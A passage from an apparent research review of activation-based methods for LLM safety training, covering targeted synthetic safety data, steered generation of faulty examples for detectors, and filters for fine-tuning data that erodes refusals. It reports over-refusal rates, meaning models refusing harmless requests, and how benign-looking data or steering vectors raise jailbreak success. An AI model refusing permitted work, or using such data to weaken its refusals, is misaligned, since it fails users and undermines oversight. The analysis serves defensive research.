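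The team also repeated the synthesis with Gemini-3-Flash writing both prompts and responses, and reports very similar performance but gives no figures. This makes it less likely that the result depends on a quirk of GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. It is more encouraging than the toxicity experiments of Li and colleagues, where performance fell by about four points when the generator changed.

The comparison doesn't establish what the targeting contributed. The Qwen Team doesn't describe how it wrote the untargeted examples, so they may differ from the targeted ones in more than subject. For instance, the targeted set could contain harmless requests that are closer to the boundary between harmless and harmful, which might explain most of the fall in over-refusal. Training one model with only the harmful half targeted and another with only the harmless half targeted would separate the effects of targeting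 each half.

Whether a developer should prefer the targeted data also depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. Accuracy weights the two error rates equally. If the measured rates are accurate, the untargeted data is better for developers who weight the attack success rate more than about 3.9 times as heavily as over-refusal (15.5 divided by 4). Many developers would do that for requests about biological weapons, but perhaps not for requests about lock-picking.

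An experiment that didn't use internal features shows how much the choice of prompts can affect this trade-off. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 5,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts 64 times each, then ranked the usable prompts by how often the answers were harmful. They trained one copy of the model on the hardest half and another on a random half, adding an equal number of harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks to each.

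| Training data | Attack success (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5 | 22.4 |
| Hardest half + harmless | 5.1 | 49.0 |
| Random half + harmless | 7.9 | 30.0 |

Training on the hardest prompts gave better protection but many more unnecessary refusals, and a smaller Llama model showed the same pattern. Gupta and colleagues conclude that selecting prompts shifts the balance between answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, rather than reducing both. They used a single random seed, so their smaller differences are also uncertain. By the Qwen Team's accuracy formula, the original model would score 83.05, the model trained on the random half 81.05, and the model trained on the hardest half 72.95. This measure can therefore rank a model with no extra safety training first, even though that model answers more than twice as many harmful requests as the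 one trained on the hardest prompts.

### Requests unlike those in WildJailbreak

WildJailbreak supplied the seed examples, the real half of the training data, the recipe for the synthetic half and the test prompts. The student's training requests were therefore much like its test requests. The student may respond differently when a user phrases a harmful request in some other way or spreads it over a long conversation, and the experiment did not measure how often this happens.

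A model's over-refusal rate can vary widely between test sets. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model on all of WildJailbreak and tested it on five collections of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The model refused about 6 per cent of requests in XSTest and 7 per cent in OKTest, but 33 per cent in PHTest, 48 per cent in EvoRefuse and 49 per cent in FalseReject. The Qwen Team's 20.5 per cent comes from one test set, so it could be far higher or lower on another.

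The experiment also doesn't directly test whether the model got better at handling the rare harms that motivated the method. If one of the 200 harmful test prompts concerns covert tracking, learning to refuse it lowers attack success by only half a percentage point. The Qwen Team reports no results for individual features, so the average could hide an improvement on rare subjects. A more direct test would be to divide the missing features into two groups and write training data for only one. People who hadn't seen that data would then write new requests about both. If the trained model refused more of the harmful requests about the group with training data, but not about the other group, the examples would have filled the intended gaps.

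### Similar experiments

The closest thing to a replication comes from a different team, Li, Yu and colleagues. They used SAE features to select existing safety prompts, whereas the Qwen Team had used them to write new ones. Their SAE was on layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B. They counted a feature as safety-related if it activated in a larger share of safety prompts than of Alpaca prompts, so this step needed no labels. They then picked prompts one at a time, each time taking the one that added the most new safety features per word.

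To test the selection, they drew five sets of 1,200 prompts from a larger safety dataset, each in a different way. They trained a copy of the same model on each set and measured how often it gave unsafe answers on six tests. Three tests use only or mostly plain harmful requests, and three use jailbreaks.

| Selection | HarmEval | S-Eval, plain | SALAD, plain | S-Eval, jailbreak | SALAD, jailbreak | Jailbreak-Distillation |
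|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.73 | 8.02 | 3.49 | 24.34 | 19.68 | 21.29 |
| Clusters of text embeddings | 1.64 | 7.46 | 2.70 | 24.41 | 17.76 | 19.35 |
| Lowest coverage | 2.00 | 6.82 | 2.27 | 26.36 | 21.76 | 20.00 |
| Highest coverage | 5.82 | 9.25 | 4.41 | 16.91 | 11.78 | 17.42 |
| Highest coverage per word | 0.55 | 6.35 | 2.23 | 17.31 | 10.02 | 16.77 |

All figures are percentages of unsafe answers. Selecting by coverage per word gave the lowest rate on five of the six tests and beat random selection on all six. These results are better evidence of a reduction in harmful answers than the Qwen Team's experiment provides.

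However, coverage alone doesn't explain the pattern. Choosing the prompts with the lowest coverage did better than random selection on three tests, while choosing those with the highest coverage, without dividing by length, gave the worst results on all three plain tests. Long prompts activate more features, so the highest-coverage method fills the dataset with long, jailbreak-like requests and leaves the model less prepared for short ones. Choosing by coverage per word may do better partly because it gives a better mix of lengths.

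Li, Yu and colleagues don't report over-refusal for this comparison, so the safer models may also have refused more harmless requests. In another of their experiments, training on 2,400 safety prompts alone led to an average of 2 per cent unsafe answers but 56 per cent over-refusal. Replacing half of those prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous raised unsafe answers to 4 per cent and cut over-refusal to 28 per cent.

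They also had a language model decide from the labels which features were safety-related, which is close to what the Qwen Team's judge does. Unsafe answers hardly changed, but average over-refusal rose from 28 to 39 per cent on the Llama model and from 16 to 19 per cent on a Qwen model. Choosing features by label worked for harmful prompts but was worse at picking useful harmless ones. The Qwen Team relied on labels and still saw over-refusal fall, but its judge may not have found the best features for the harmless half of the data.

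Features can also lower attack success without any new text. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) recorded the average strength of each SAE feature on WildJailbreak prompts that had failed to get a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B. They used LoRA to train the model so that successful jailbreaks produced feature strengths closer to that average. On 1,988 prompts held out from training, jailbreak success fell from 46 to 7 per cent, a drop far too large to result from chance in the choice of prompts. Over-refusal on OR-Bench, a separate collection, was 3.5 per cent before training and 3.0 per cent after. But OR-Bench isn't made up of harmless requests written like jailbreaks, which Gupta and colleagues found their models refused most.

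## Can a steered model supply the bad examples that safety training needs?

Training a safety classifier requires examples of bad answers. A developer can get them by prompting a model to misbehave, or by giving it an ordinary request and using a steering vector to push it towards the fault. Deshpande and colleagues compared these two sources by training fault detectors on each and testing them on unsteered responses.

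### Making the violations

They studied four faults: sycophancy, toxicity, unfaithfulness and hallucination. An unfaithful answer makes claims that a supplied document doesn't support, while a hallucinated answer gets facts wrong with no document involved. The examples of unfaithfulness came from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which people marked the unsupported passages. The toxic examples came from RealToxicityPrompts, which contains sentence openings and continuations. For sycophancy and hallucination, they used pairs of answers from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*.

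For each fault, the team randomly paired 128 violating responses with 128 compliant ones. It put each response in a prompt asking whether the response has the fault, and recorded the activations at the last token. The vectors therefore come from a model reading and judging faults, but the team used them to make the model commit faults.

The team turned the activations into a vector in four ways:

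- Contrastive activation addition (CAA) takes the mean difference between the two groups.
- Normalised CAA divides that difference by its length.
- Logistic regression fits a linear classifier to the two groups and uses its weights as the direction.
- A recursive feature machine repeatedly fits a non-linear predictor and takes the direction to which its predictions are most sensitive.

OLMo-2, an open model with versions of 7 and 32 billion parameters, then wrote responses with the vector added at every layer. The prompts did not ask for bad responses. For unfaithfulness, they asked for an answer that the document supports, so any unsupported claim had to come from the steering or from the model's ordinary mistakes. With ten steering strengths from 0.1 to 1.0, this produced 320 sets of 100 responses each.

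### What stronger steering does to the text

The team measured steering success by having Claude Haiku 4.5 rate, from 1 to 5, how clearly each response showed the fault. A reward model scored coherence. The team measured variety within a response by how long the text runs before repeated words become too common. It measured variety across the set by compressing all the responses together, since texts that share many phrases compress to a smaller file.

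As steering strength rose, the responses showed the fault more clearly and became less coherent. For toxicity, however, the correlations between strength and success were only 0.12 and 0.14. Variety within a response fell for every combination of model and fault except toxicity on the 32B model, though the correlations for unfaithfulness and toxicity were close to zero. Variety across the set of responses fell in seven of the eight combinations, with correlations as low as −0.93, but rose for sycophancy on the 7B model, with a correlation of +0.73. Responses mostly got shorter on the 7B model and longer on the 32B model.

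The correlations reported by Deshpande and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that steering harms variety across the set more than variety within a response. A correlation measures how steadily something falls, not how far. A value of −0.93 shows that variety across the set falls reliably as steering gets stronger, but the loss could be large or small. Each correlation for variety across the set also uses only ten points, one per steering strength, and each point summarises 100 responses, which averages out most of the noise. The correlations for variety within a response use 1,000 individual responses, without this averaging.

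Variety across the whole set of bad examples probably matters most for training a classifier. Suppose 800 sycophantic answers each use a rich vocabulary and look varied when read alone, but nearly all open by praising the user's insight. The classifier learns from the differences between the bad answers as a group and the good ones, so it can fit the training data just by detecting the praise. It will then miss an answer that flatters the user by leaving out a correction.

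Steering can make a dataset more varied or less. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) steered four models as the models wrote sentiment and topic examples in 11 languages, including Amharic, Maltese and Javanese. They used a language vector, which pointed towards the target language, and a "quality" vector, which pointed towards human-written text and away from versions of it that had been machine-translated into another language and back. When the prompt already contained examples, steering Llama-3.1-8B with the language vector at an early layer raised the average distance between text embeddings, a measure of variety, by 57 per cent. Applying the quality vector at a middle layer of the same model reduced that distance by 45 per cent.

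Training on text from early-layer quality steering, with no examples in the prompt, also improved small classifiers. It helped in 43 of 44 combinations of model and language when Cegin and colleagues used validation data to choose the best strength for each. With one strength per model, it helped in 35 of the 44. A vector towards human writing may add variety because human writing is varied, whereas a vector towards a single fault pushes every response towards the same kind of text. But the experiment used no safety data, so it shows only that the loss of variety depends on the direction and the layer.

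A steering vector can also have unintended effects on a model's behaviour. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found that steering for one trait could raise the success of jailbreaks by up to 57 per cent or lower it by up to 50 per cent, because the vectors overlap with the directions that govern refusal.

The smaller OLMo model seemed to respond better to steering. On a combined score for success, coherence and variety within a response, it did significantly better than the larger 32B model in 8 of 16 combinations of fault and method, and significantly worse in 2. However, both models received the same range of steering strengths, and the 32B model may have needed a different one. Models can differ greatly in how much steering they tolerate. Cegin and colleagues found that Llama models often produced repetitive or empty outputs at the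 upper end of a range from 1 to 4, while Gemma models stayed stable at 100.

### How good are the resulting detectors?

To train detectors, the team used text from the 7B model only, at seven steering strengths from 0.4 to 1.0. Each training set combined compliant responses from the original dataset with violations from one of three sources: the original dataset, OLMo-2 prompted to show the fault, or OLMo-2 steered to show it. The detector was Mistral-7B, trained with LoRA to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a response has the fault. Its score for a response is the probability of "yes".

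The steered responses replaced real violations and were labelled as violations, but some of these labels are probably wrong. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAA shifts behaviour in the wrong direction on many inputs. A response shifted the wrong way may be a good answer, which the detector then learns to flag.

The team measured the detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant response, with ties counting as half. For example, if two violations score 0.9 and 0.4, and three compliant responses score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the violation scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 however rare violations are. This makes results easy to compare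 across datasets, but it also means that a detector with a high AUROC can raise many false alarms per real violation when violations are rare.

| Fault | Real violations | Prompted violations | Best steered violations | Steered runs that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
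| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

The best steered data beat prompted data on three of the four faults, but only 29 of the 112 steering runs did better than prompting. In a further test on unfaithfulness, the team steered one layer at a time with normalised CAA and counted 12 of 24 runs as beating prompting, though the scores in the paper's appendix show 11. The paper's abstract adds the team's two counts together and reports 41 of 136. The best single-layer run scored almost as high as the best all-layer run (0.692 against 0.697), but single-layer steering was less reliable, since all seven all-layer runs with normalised CAA beat prompting on unfaithfulness.

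The "best steered" column overstates steering's performance because it compares the highest test score from 28 runs with the score from a single prompted run. If a developer chose the setting by its validation score instead, steering would still score higher than prompting on unfaithfulness but slightly lower on hallucination, at 0.988 against 0.989.

The test sets for hallucination and sycophancy also look small. Their AUROC scores are all multiples of 0.0002, as expected with 50 violating and 50 compliant responses. If the sets are that size, the lead on hallucination amounts to 5 of 2,500 pairs. The four-point lead on sycophancy could also be due to chance, since an AUROC near 0.76 would have a standard error of about 0.05. Steering has a clear advantage only on unfaithfulness, where the best steered data closed about half the gap between prompted and real violations.

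The useful range of steering strengths (λ) can be narrow. On hallucination, plain CAA's AUROC fell from 0.988 at a strength of 0.4 to 0.653 at 0.7, while normalised CAA did best at 0.9. The plain vector keeps its original length, so it can change the activations much more than the normalised one at the same strength.

Toxicity may have failed simply because stronger steering hardly made the text more toxic, so many of the "toxic" training examples were probably harmless. The detectors still reached about 0.81, perhaps because they read the sentence opening as well as the continuation. Steering leaves the opening unchanged, and openings that lead to toxic continuations may differ from other openings.

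The experiment measures how well steered text can replace real violations, not whether adding it to them helps. When Deshpande and colleagues added steered examples to the real violations, even poor steering settings scored roughly as well as real data alone. They therefore replaced the real violations instead, which spread the scores out enough to compare settings. A developer who already has hundreds of real violations may gain little from steering. For a developer who has very few, we can't tell whether turning them into a steering vector is better than training on them directly, because the experiment lacks a detector trained on the 128 real violations that went into the vector plus the 100 held back for tuning.

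### Choosing the steering strength

Training a detector for every setting is expensive, so the team looked for a cheaper way to choose one. It suggests rating a small batch of responses for success, coherence and variety, and picking the setting with the highest harmonic mean. For three scores s, c and d, this is

HM = 3 / (1/s + 1/c + 1/d).

The harmonic mean, unlike an ordinary average, stays low if any one score is low. The team first rescales each score so that the worst setting for a given fault and method gets 0 and the best gets 1. The numbers below are invented to show the effect.

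| Strength | Success | Coherence | Variety | HM without variety | HM with variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers usually judge steering by success and coherence, which here would favour a strength of 0.8. Adding variety changes the choice to 0.6, because the responses at 0.8 are too similar. Because of the rescaling, the setting with the lowest result on any measure scores zero even if that result is adequate, as the success rate at 0.4 may be. Since each method has its own scale, the rule is better suited to choosing a strength for one method than to choosing between methods.

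Across the 28 runs for each fault, these measures correlated with the detector's AUROC as follows. In the last row, variety is the share of four-word sequences that are distinct.

| Measure | Hallucination | Toxicity | Unfaithfulness | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | −0.77 | −0.79 | −0.57 | −0.41 |
| Coherence | +0.81 | +0.88 | +0.60 | −0.69 |
| HM of success and coherence | +0.29 | +0.08 | −0.05 | +0.38 |
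| HM with variety within a response | +0.36 | +0.18 | +0.10 | +0.35 |
| HM with variety across the set (compression) | +0.29 | +0.49 | +0.11 | +0.38 |
| HM with variety across the set (word sequences) | +0.31 | +0.43 | +0.27 | +0.43 |

In this range of strengths, the responses that showed the fault most clearly made the worst training data. Coherence alone predicted AUROC better than the combined rule for three of the faults, but it correlated negatively with AUROC for sycophancy. The combined rule's correlations were positive for all four faults, but modest. Even a correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in AUROC, and none of the combined scores reached statistical significance for hallucination or unfaithfulness. Adding variety made little difference for sycophancy unless the team measured variety by word sequences.

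The rule worked better in the one-layer test, where the correlation with AUROC was 0.62 to 0.65 for the three versions that include variety, but that test covered only one fault and one method. A developer could reasonably use the rule to discard bad settings before training, but should still train detectors on several of the remaining ones.

### Does the detector learn the fault or the source?

Every violation in the steered training sets came from OLMo-2, and every compliant response came from the original dataset. A detector could therefore separate the two groups by OLMo-2's phrasing, the slight incoherence that steering causes, or a difference in length, without learning to recognise the violation itself. Deshpande and colleagues warn that detectors may overfit to the changes in length and variety, and they recommend testing on an independent collection of real harmful text before deployment.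 Steering could also leave subtler traces that survive filtering and are harder to measure than length.

Testing on real responses partly addresses this concern. The test sets contain no steered text, so a detector that had learned only to spot steered OLMo-2 should score about 0.5. The best detectors scored well above that, so they learned something that carries over to real responses, though not necessarily the fault itself.

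In RAGTruth, for example, longer answers are more likely to contain unsupported claims. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) examined the dataset's Llama-2-13B answers and found that the share with at least one unsupported claim rose from 27 per cent in the shortest fifth to 85 per cent in the longest. Using only the number of tokens to detect these answers gave an AUROC of 0.75. The best steered detector scored lower, at 0.697, though on a different set of answers. Among answers of similar length, the token count was little better than chance.

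Answer length also predicts hallucination outside RAGTruth. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested hallucination detectors on three collections of factual questions. On answers from a Mistral model, length alone had an average AUROC of 0.693, while Eigenscore, a much more elaborate method, had 0.694.

A hallucination detector can also score well by recognizing the type of task. RAGTruth includes question answering, summarization and a task that turns structured data into prose, and the last produces far more unsupported claims. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule that calls every answer to the structured-data task a hallucination and every other answer sound. On answers from Llama-2-7B, the rule had an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.70 to 0.75 for four published detectors. Steering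 changes the response but not the prompt, so a detector trained on steered data could still learn to associate structured data with unsupported claims.

OLMo-2 wrote both the prompted and the steered violations, so the two sets should do equally well if all that mattered was recognising its writing. But the prompts also limited length, asking for about three sentences for unfaithfulness, at most five for hallucination, and at most two for sycophancy and toxicity. Steered responses had no such instruction and could run to 256 tokens.

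This could explain part of steering's clearest win. Agnimo and colleagues count an average of 194 tokens per answer in RAGTruth, so a detector trained on three-sentence violations and full-length compliant answers may learn that short answers are unfaithful, when the opposite is true of real answers. The detector trained on prompted data would then score badly because of the length instruction in the prompt, not because prompting produces less realistic faults. Repeating the comparison with violations and compliant answers of similar length would show how much of steering's lead remains.

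Researchers who generate hallucinations by prompting have tried to solve similar problems. *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024) matched the style of synthetic hallucinations to that of good answers, so that a detector couldn't tell them apart by style alone. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors to find false claims in reviews of scientific papers, using errors that Qwen3-32B had inserted. The detectors did about as well on errors inserted by Mistral or Llama models. On 1,161 real reviews, one detector found all 20 errors that human annotators had identified, but its false-positive rate was 22 per cent.

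A direct test for steering would have OLMo-2 write the compliant examples too, while steered with a vector of the same length that points in an unrelated direction. Both groups would then share the model's phrasing and much of the general damage that steering does to a text. If the detector still found real faults, those two shortcuts couldn't account for its score.

### Examples to avoid instead of imitate

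Steered text can also serve as a bad example for the chat model itself. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team first tried to make good examples instead, by steering a model toward better answers that it could learn to imitate during reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model writes several answers to each prompt and becomes more likely to write those that earn a high reward. The attempt didn't work because adding a vector was not enough to make the model solve problems that need several exact steps. It also risked making the text less fluent, which the model might then copy.

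The team turned to bad answers because a fault is easier to induce than a correct solution, and because clumsy wording matters less in text that the model is learning to avoid. It chose endless repetition, a fault so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning has few opportunities to penalise it.

To find the responsible features, the team collected answers that had fallen into loops and compared the same token at its first and last occurrence. Some SAE features became much more active as the loop continued. Amplifying those features made normal answers repetitive, and suppressing them reduced repetition. But they also activated during harmless repetition, such as restating a question or copying the options in a multiple-choice test, so the team decided not to train the model to suppress them. Doing so might have damaged its ability to repeat things when it should.

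Instead, it added one steered answer to each group of answers that the model wrote during training. The training algorithm judges each answer against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose four normal answers all earn a reward of 1. Each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. If a repetitive answer with a reward of 0 replaces one of them, the mean falls to 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The three normal answers now have an advantage of about +0.58 and the repetitive one about −1.73, so the model learns to avoid repetition.

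The team tested this on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters, measuring how often they repeated themselves endlessly on about 10,000 held-out prompts. When training included the steered answers, repetition dropped sharply early on and kept falling to a very low level in all three models. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only slightly.

The effects on other abilities were mixed. Scores on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, rose by 5.6, 2.3 and 5.8 points for the three models, in order from smallest to largest. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, they changed by −0.3, +0.8 and +1.1. Scores for following instructions fell by 1.9, 2.1 and 0.7 points, compared with changes of −2.2, −0.6 and +0.3 under ordinary training, so the steered answers may have slightly worsened instruction following in the two larger models.

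The experiment shows that a rare fault is easier to train away when it appears regularly during training, but it doesn't show that steering is needed to produce the examples. A developer could create a loop by copying a sentence fifty times, and the team compared its method only with ordinary reinforcement learning. Steering might still have an advantage because it produces loops more like those the model generates without steering.

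Repetition is also an unusually easy fault to train away with steered examples, because it is easy to see and because the damage steering does to the text is itself what the model should avoid. A sycophantic answer produced by steering may be less fluent than the normal answers as well as more flattering. If clumsy writing lowers the reward, the model could learn to write more smoothly and still flatter the user.

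## Can internal features pick out training data that would weaken safety?

Developers often fine-tune a chat model for a particular job, such as answering medical questions or writing code. This can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if nothing in the new data looks harmful. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. After this training, the model gave harmful answers to about 62 per cent of the requests in DirectHarm4, a test set of harmful requests, up from 11 per cent before.

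A small part of the training data may cause much of the loss of safety. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which fine-tuning on 100 selected harmless examples raised the attack success rate above 70 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for 100 random ones. Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics questions, which a filter for harmful content would let through. If developers can identify such examples from a model's activations, they can remove them before training.

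Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation for the damage. They measured Llama 3 8B's activations along two directions before and after fine-tuning. One direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the other separates harmful answers from refusals. On harmful requests, fine-tuning moved the activations only slightly along the first direction but much further along the second. The model could apparently still recognise a harmful request but had become more willing to do whatever the user asked. Training on thousands of compliant answers could have this effect regardless of their subject.

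### Comparing a training answer with the model's own

Some filters estimate how far a training answer would move the model from what it would have written anyway. Screening with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy, compares the projection of the training answer with that of the model's own answer to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues make this comparison along a direction for compliance. They compute the direction like a steering vector, as the mean difference in activation between harmful answers and refusals to the same 100 harmful requests, and divide it by its length to get v̂. The score for a training example is

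score = (h(training answer) − h(model's own answer)) · v̂,

where h is the mean activation over an answer's tokens at the chosen layer. They choose the layer where refusals and harmful answers are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group.

Suppose v̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and a training answer has the activation (4, 3). Its projection is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. If the model's own answer has the activation (1, 2), its projection is 2.2, and the score is the difference, 2.6. A second training answer at (5, 3) has a higher projection, 5.4, but the model's own answer to that prompt is at (5, 2.5), with a projection of 5.0, so the score is only 0.4. Filtering by the training answers' projections alone would remove the second example first, whereas filtering by score removes the first, because the model already answers the second prompt in much the same way.

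Generating the model's own answer to every prompt is slow, so Zhang and colleagues use the activation at the last token of the prompt instead. They report a correlation above 0.9 between the resulting score and GPT-4's ratings of compliance. However, each point in that correlation is the average for a set of responses, and many of the sets consist of refusals. For two of the datasets, the responses were stock phrases such as "Sure! Allow me to". The correlation shows that the score separates refusing from agreeing, which is easier than ranking thousands of ordinary answers by how much they would weaken safety.

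To test the filter, the team removed the 2,000 highest-scoring examples from sets of 10,000 and trained on the rest with LoRA. The table shows the attack success rate on DirectHarm4, in per cent. Dolly is a collection of human-written instructions and answers.

| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | All 10,000 examples | Highest-scoring 2,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.00 | 61.75 | 32.50 |
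| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.00 | 80.50 | 47.00 |
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.75 | 23.75 | 14.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.50 | 61.75 | 26.75 |

The filter removed between half and nearly all of the damage, but three of the four models still answered harmful requests far more often than before fine-tuning. The experiment has no version with 2,000 random examples removed, so some of the improvement may come from training on less data. The paper also doesn't report whether the filtered models were less useful. The table leaves out the paper's Dolly results for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which seem to contain copying errors. One comparison method has identical scores for both models on all three safety tests, and another's scores for Llama 3 match those of the unfiltered Qwen2.5.

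Zhang and colleagues did compare their score with a text-based filter in a different experiment. They ranked examples either by their own score or by the guard model Llama Guard 3's estimate of how likely each one was to be unsafe. They then trained models on only the 1,000 highest-ranked or 1,000 lowest-ranked examples. These are the results for Llama 3.1, again in per cent of harmful requests answered:

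| Ranked by | Alpaca, highest | Alpaca, lowest | Dolly, highest | Dolly, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 40.25 | 18.75 | 40.75 | 55.25 |
| Compliance score | 47.00 | 0.75 | 84.75 | 3.25 |

On Dolly, training on the examples that Llama Guard rated safest weakened safety more than training on those it rated most dangerous. The compliance score ranked the two extremes correctly on both datasets. The gaps are large enough to show that the activations contain information that Llama Guard lacks, but testing only the extremes doesn't show how well either ranking works for removing a fifth of a dataset.

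### Comparing an example with refusals and harmful answers

*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (LARF) measures whether a training example's activation is closer to those of harmful answers or to those of refusals, without using the model's own answer. To find the layer that most affects refusal, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) strengthen and then weaken each layer's weights by 10 or 20 per cent, and count how often the model refuses 110 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to "kill time". In Llama 3 8B, layer 13 had the largest effect, with a sensitivity score of 370. This means the strengthened model refused either 37 more of these requests than the weakened one, if the weights changed by 10 per cent, or 74 more, if they changed by 20 per cent.

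At that layer, they average the last-token activations of 100 refusals to get r_safe, and those of 100 harmful answers to the same requests to get r_unsafe. An example with activation r then gets the score

score = cos(r, r_unsafe) − cos(r, r_safe),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If r_unsafe is (1, 0), r_safe is (0, 1) and r is (4, 3), the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

Li, Li and colleagues used LARF to remove the 2,000 highest-scoring examples from sets of 10,000 about programming, medical research or mathematics. They trained Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on the rest and compared the results with the average of three runs that removed 2,000 random examples. Attack success on DirectHarm4 was 4.25 to 6 points lower with LARF in four of the nine combinations of model and dataset. In the other five, it was lower by at most 0.75 points, or about three answers if the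 test has 400 requests, as the scores suggest. Usefulness stayed within one point of the random baseline in all nine. For example, Llama 3 scored 53.05 per cent on programming problems either way. On three larger models trained on the medical data, attack success fell by 0.5, 0.75 and 6 points.

These gains are much smaller than those in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, partly because the comparison is stricter and partly because the specialised datasets did less damage. When Zhang and colleagues ran LARF on Alpaca and Dolly, it prevented most of the damage that their own filter did. Attack success was 0.75 to 8 points higher with LARF than with their filter in the four cases in the first table. LARF took about 10 minutes to score 10,000 examples, compared with 30 for their filter.

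The highest-scoring examples tend to be long and are often lists. In Alpaca, the 1,000 answers with the highest LARF scores, computed using Llama 3, averaged 354 tokens, and 516 of them were point-by-point lists. The lowest-scoring 1,000 averaged 47 tokens and included four lists. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that refusals are usually short, so training on long, structured answers disrupts the model's tendency to refuse. Zhang and colleagues also found that their high-scoring examples were longer and more open-ended.

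The highest- and lowest-scoring examples also differ in answer length, which makes experiments that compare them harder to interpret. Neither team tested a filter that removes the longest answers, which would need no activations. The random baselines are also unstable. Both teams trained Llama 3.1 on 1,000 random Dolly examples, using similar settings and the same judge, but attack success on DirectHarm4 was 54 per cent in the LARF experiments and 21.5 per cent in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

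### Do one model's scores work for another?

Companies often use one dataset to train several models, and scoring it again for each is expensive. *DataShield* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which shares its short title with Zhang and colleagues' paper, tested whether different models flag the same examples. It used Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Gemma 2 to score Alpaca and Dolly, and flagged the 20 per cent of examples that each model scored as riskiest. On average, the examples flagged by both models in a pair made up 51 per cent of those flagged by either on Alpaca, and 42 per cent on Dolly. This means two models agreed on about two-thirds of the examples each flagged in Alpaca and three-fifths in Dolly, well above the one-fifth expected by chance. At this cutoff, the correlation between their rankings was only 0.08 on Alpaca and 0.22 on Dolly.

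The models also flagged different kinds of tasks. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 mostly flagged general questions and brainstorming in the Dolly dataset. Mistral flagged more examples of extracting information from a passage, and Gemma 2 flagged more summaries. If these scores measured only a property of the text, the flagged examples should have been more similar across models.

Wu and colleagues try to cancel out such quirks by averaging scores from Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They also replace LARF's two average vectors with two subspaces. For each model, they find the 16 directions that best capture the activations of 100 harmful answers, and another 16 for 100 refusals. The alignment of an activation h with a subspace is the share of its squared length that lies inside:

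φ(h, U) = ‖UUᵀh‖² / ‖h‖²,

where the columns of U are the 16 directions. An example's risk is its alignment with the harmful subspace minus its alignment with the refusal subspace, averaged over the three models.

A subspace can represent several kinds of harm that an average would merge into one direction. Suppose answers about malware have the activation (1, 0, 0) and answers about fraud have (0, 1, 0). Their average is (0.5, 0.5, 0). A new example at (2, 0, 1) has a squared length of 5, of which 4 lies in the plane containing both kinds of harm, so its alignment with the plane is 0.8. Only 2 of the 5 lies along the average direction, so its alignment with the average is 0.4.

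The team removed the riskiest 20 per cent of Alpaca or Dolly and trained four models that had not been used for scoring on the rest. The table shows attack success on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, after training on Dolly. It also compares LARF's results using scores from a different model with its results using scores from the model being trained.

| Model trained | All data | Random removal | LARF, another model's scores | LARF, own scores | Wu and colleagues' filter |
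|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 78.5 | 73.1 | 35.6 | 26.3 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.5 | 34.8 | 28.5 | 25.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 63.2 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 28.4 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 38.4 | 29.3 | 21.3 | 26.3 | 11.6 |

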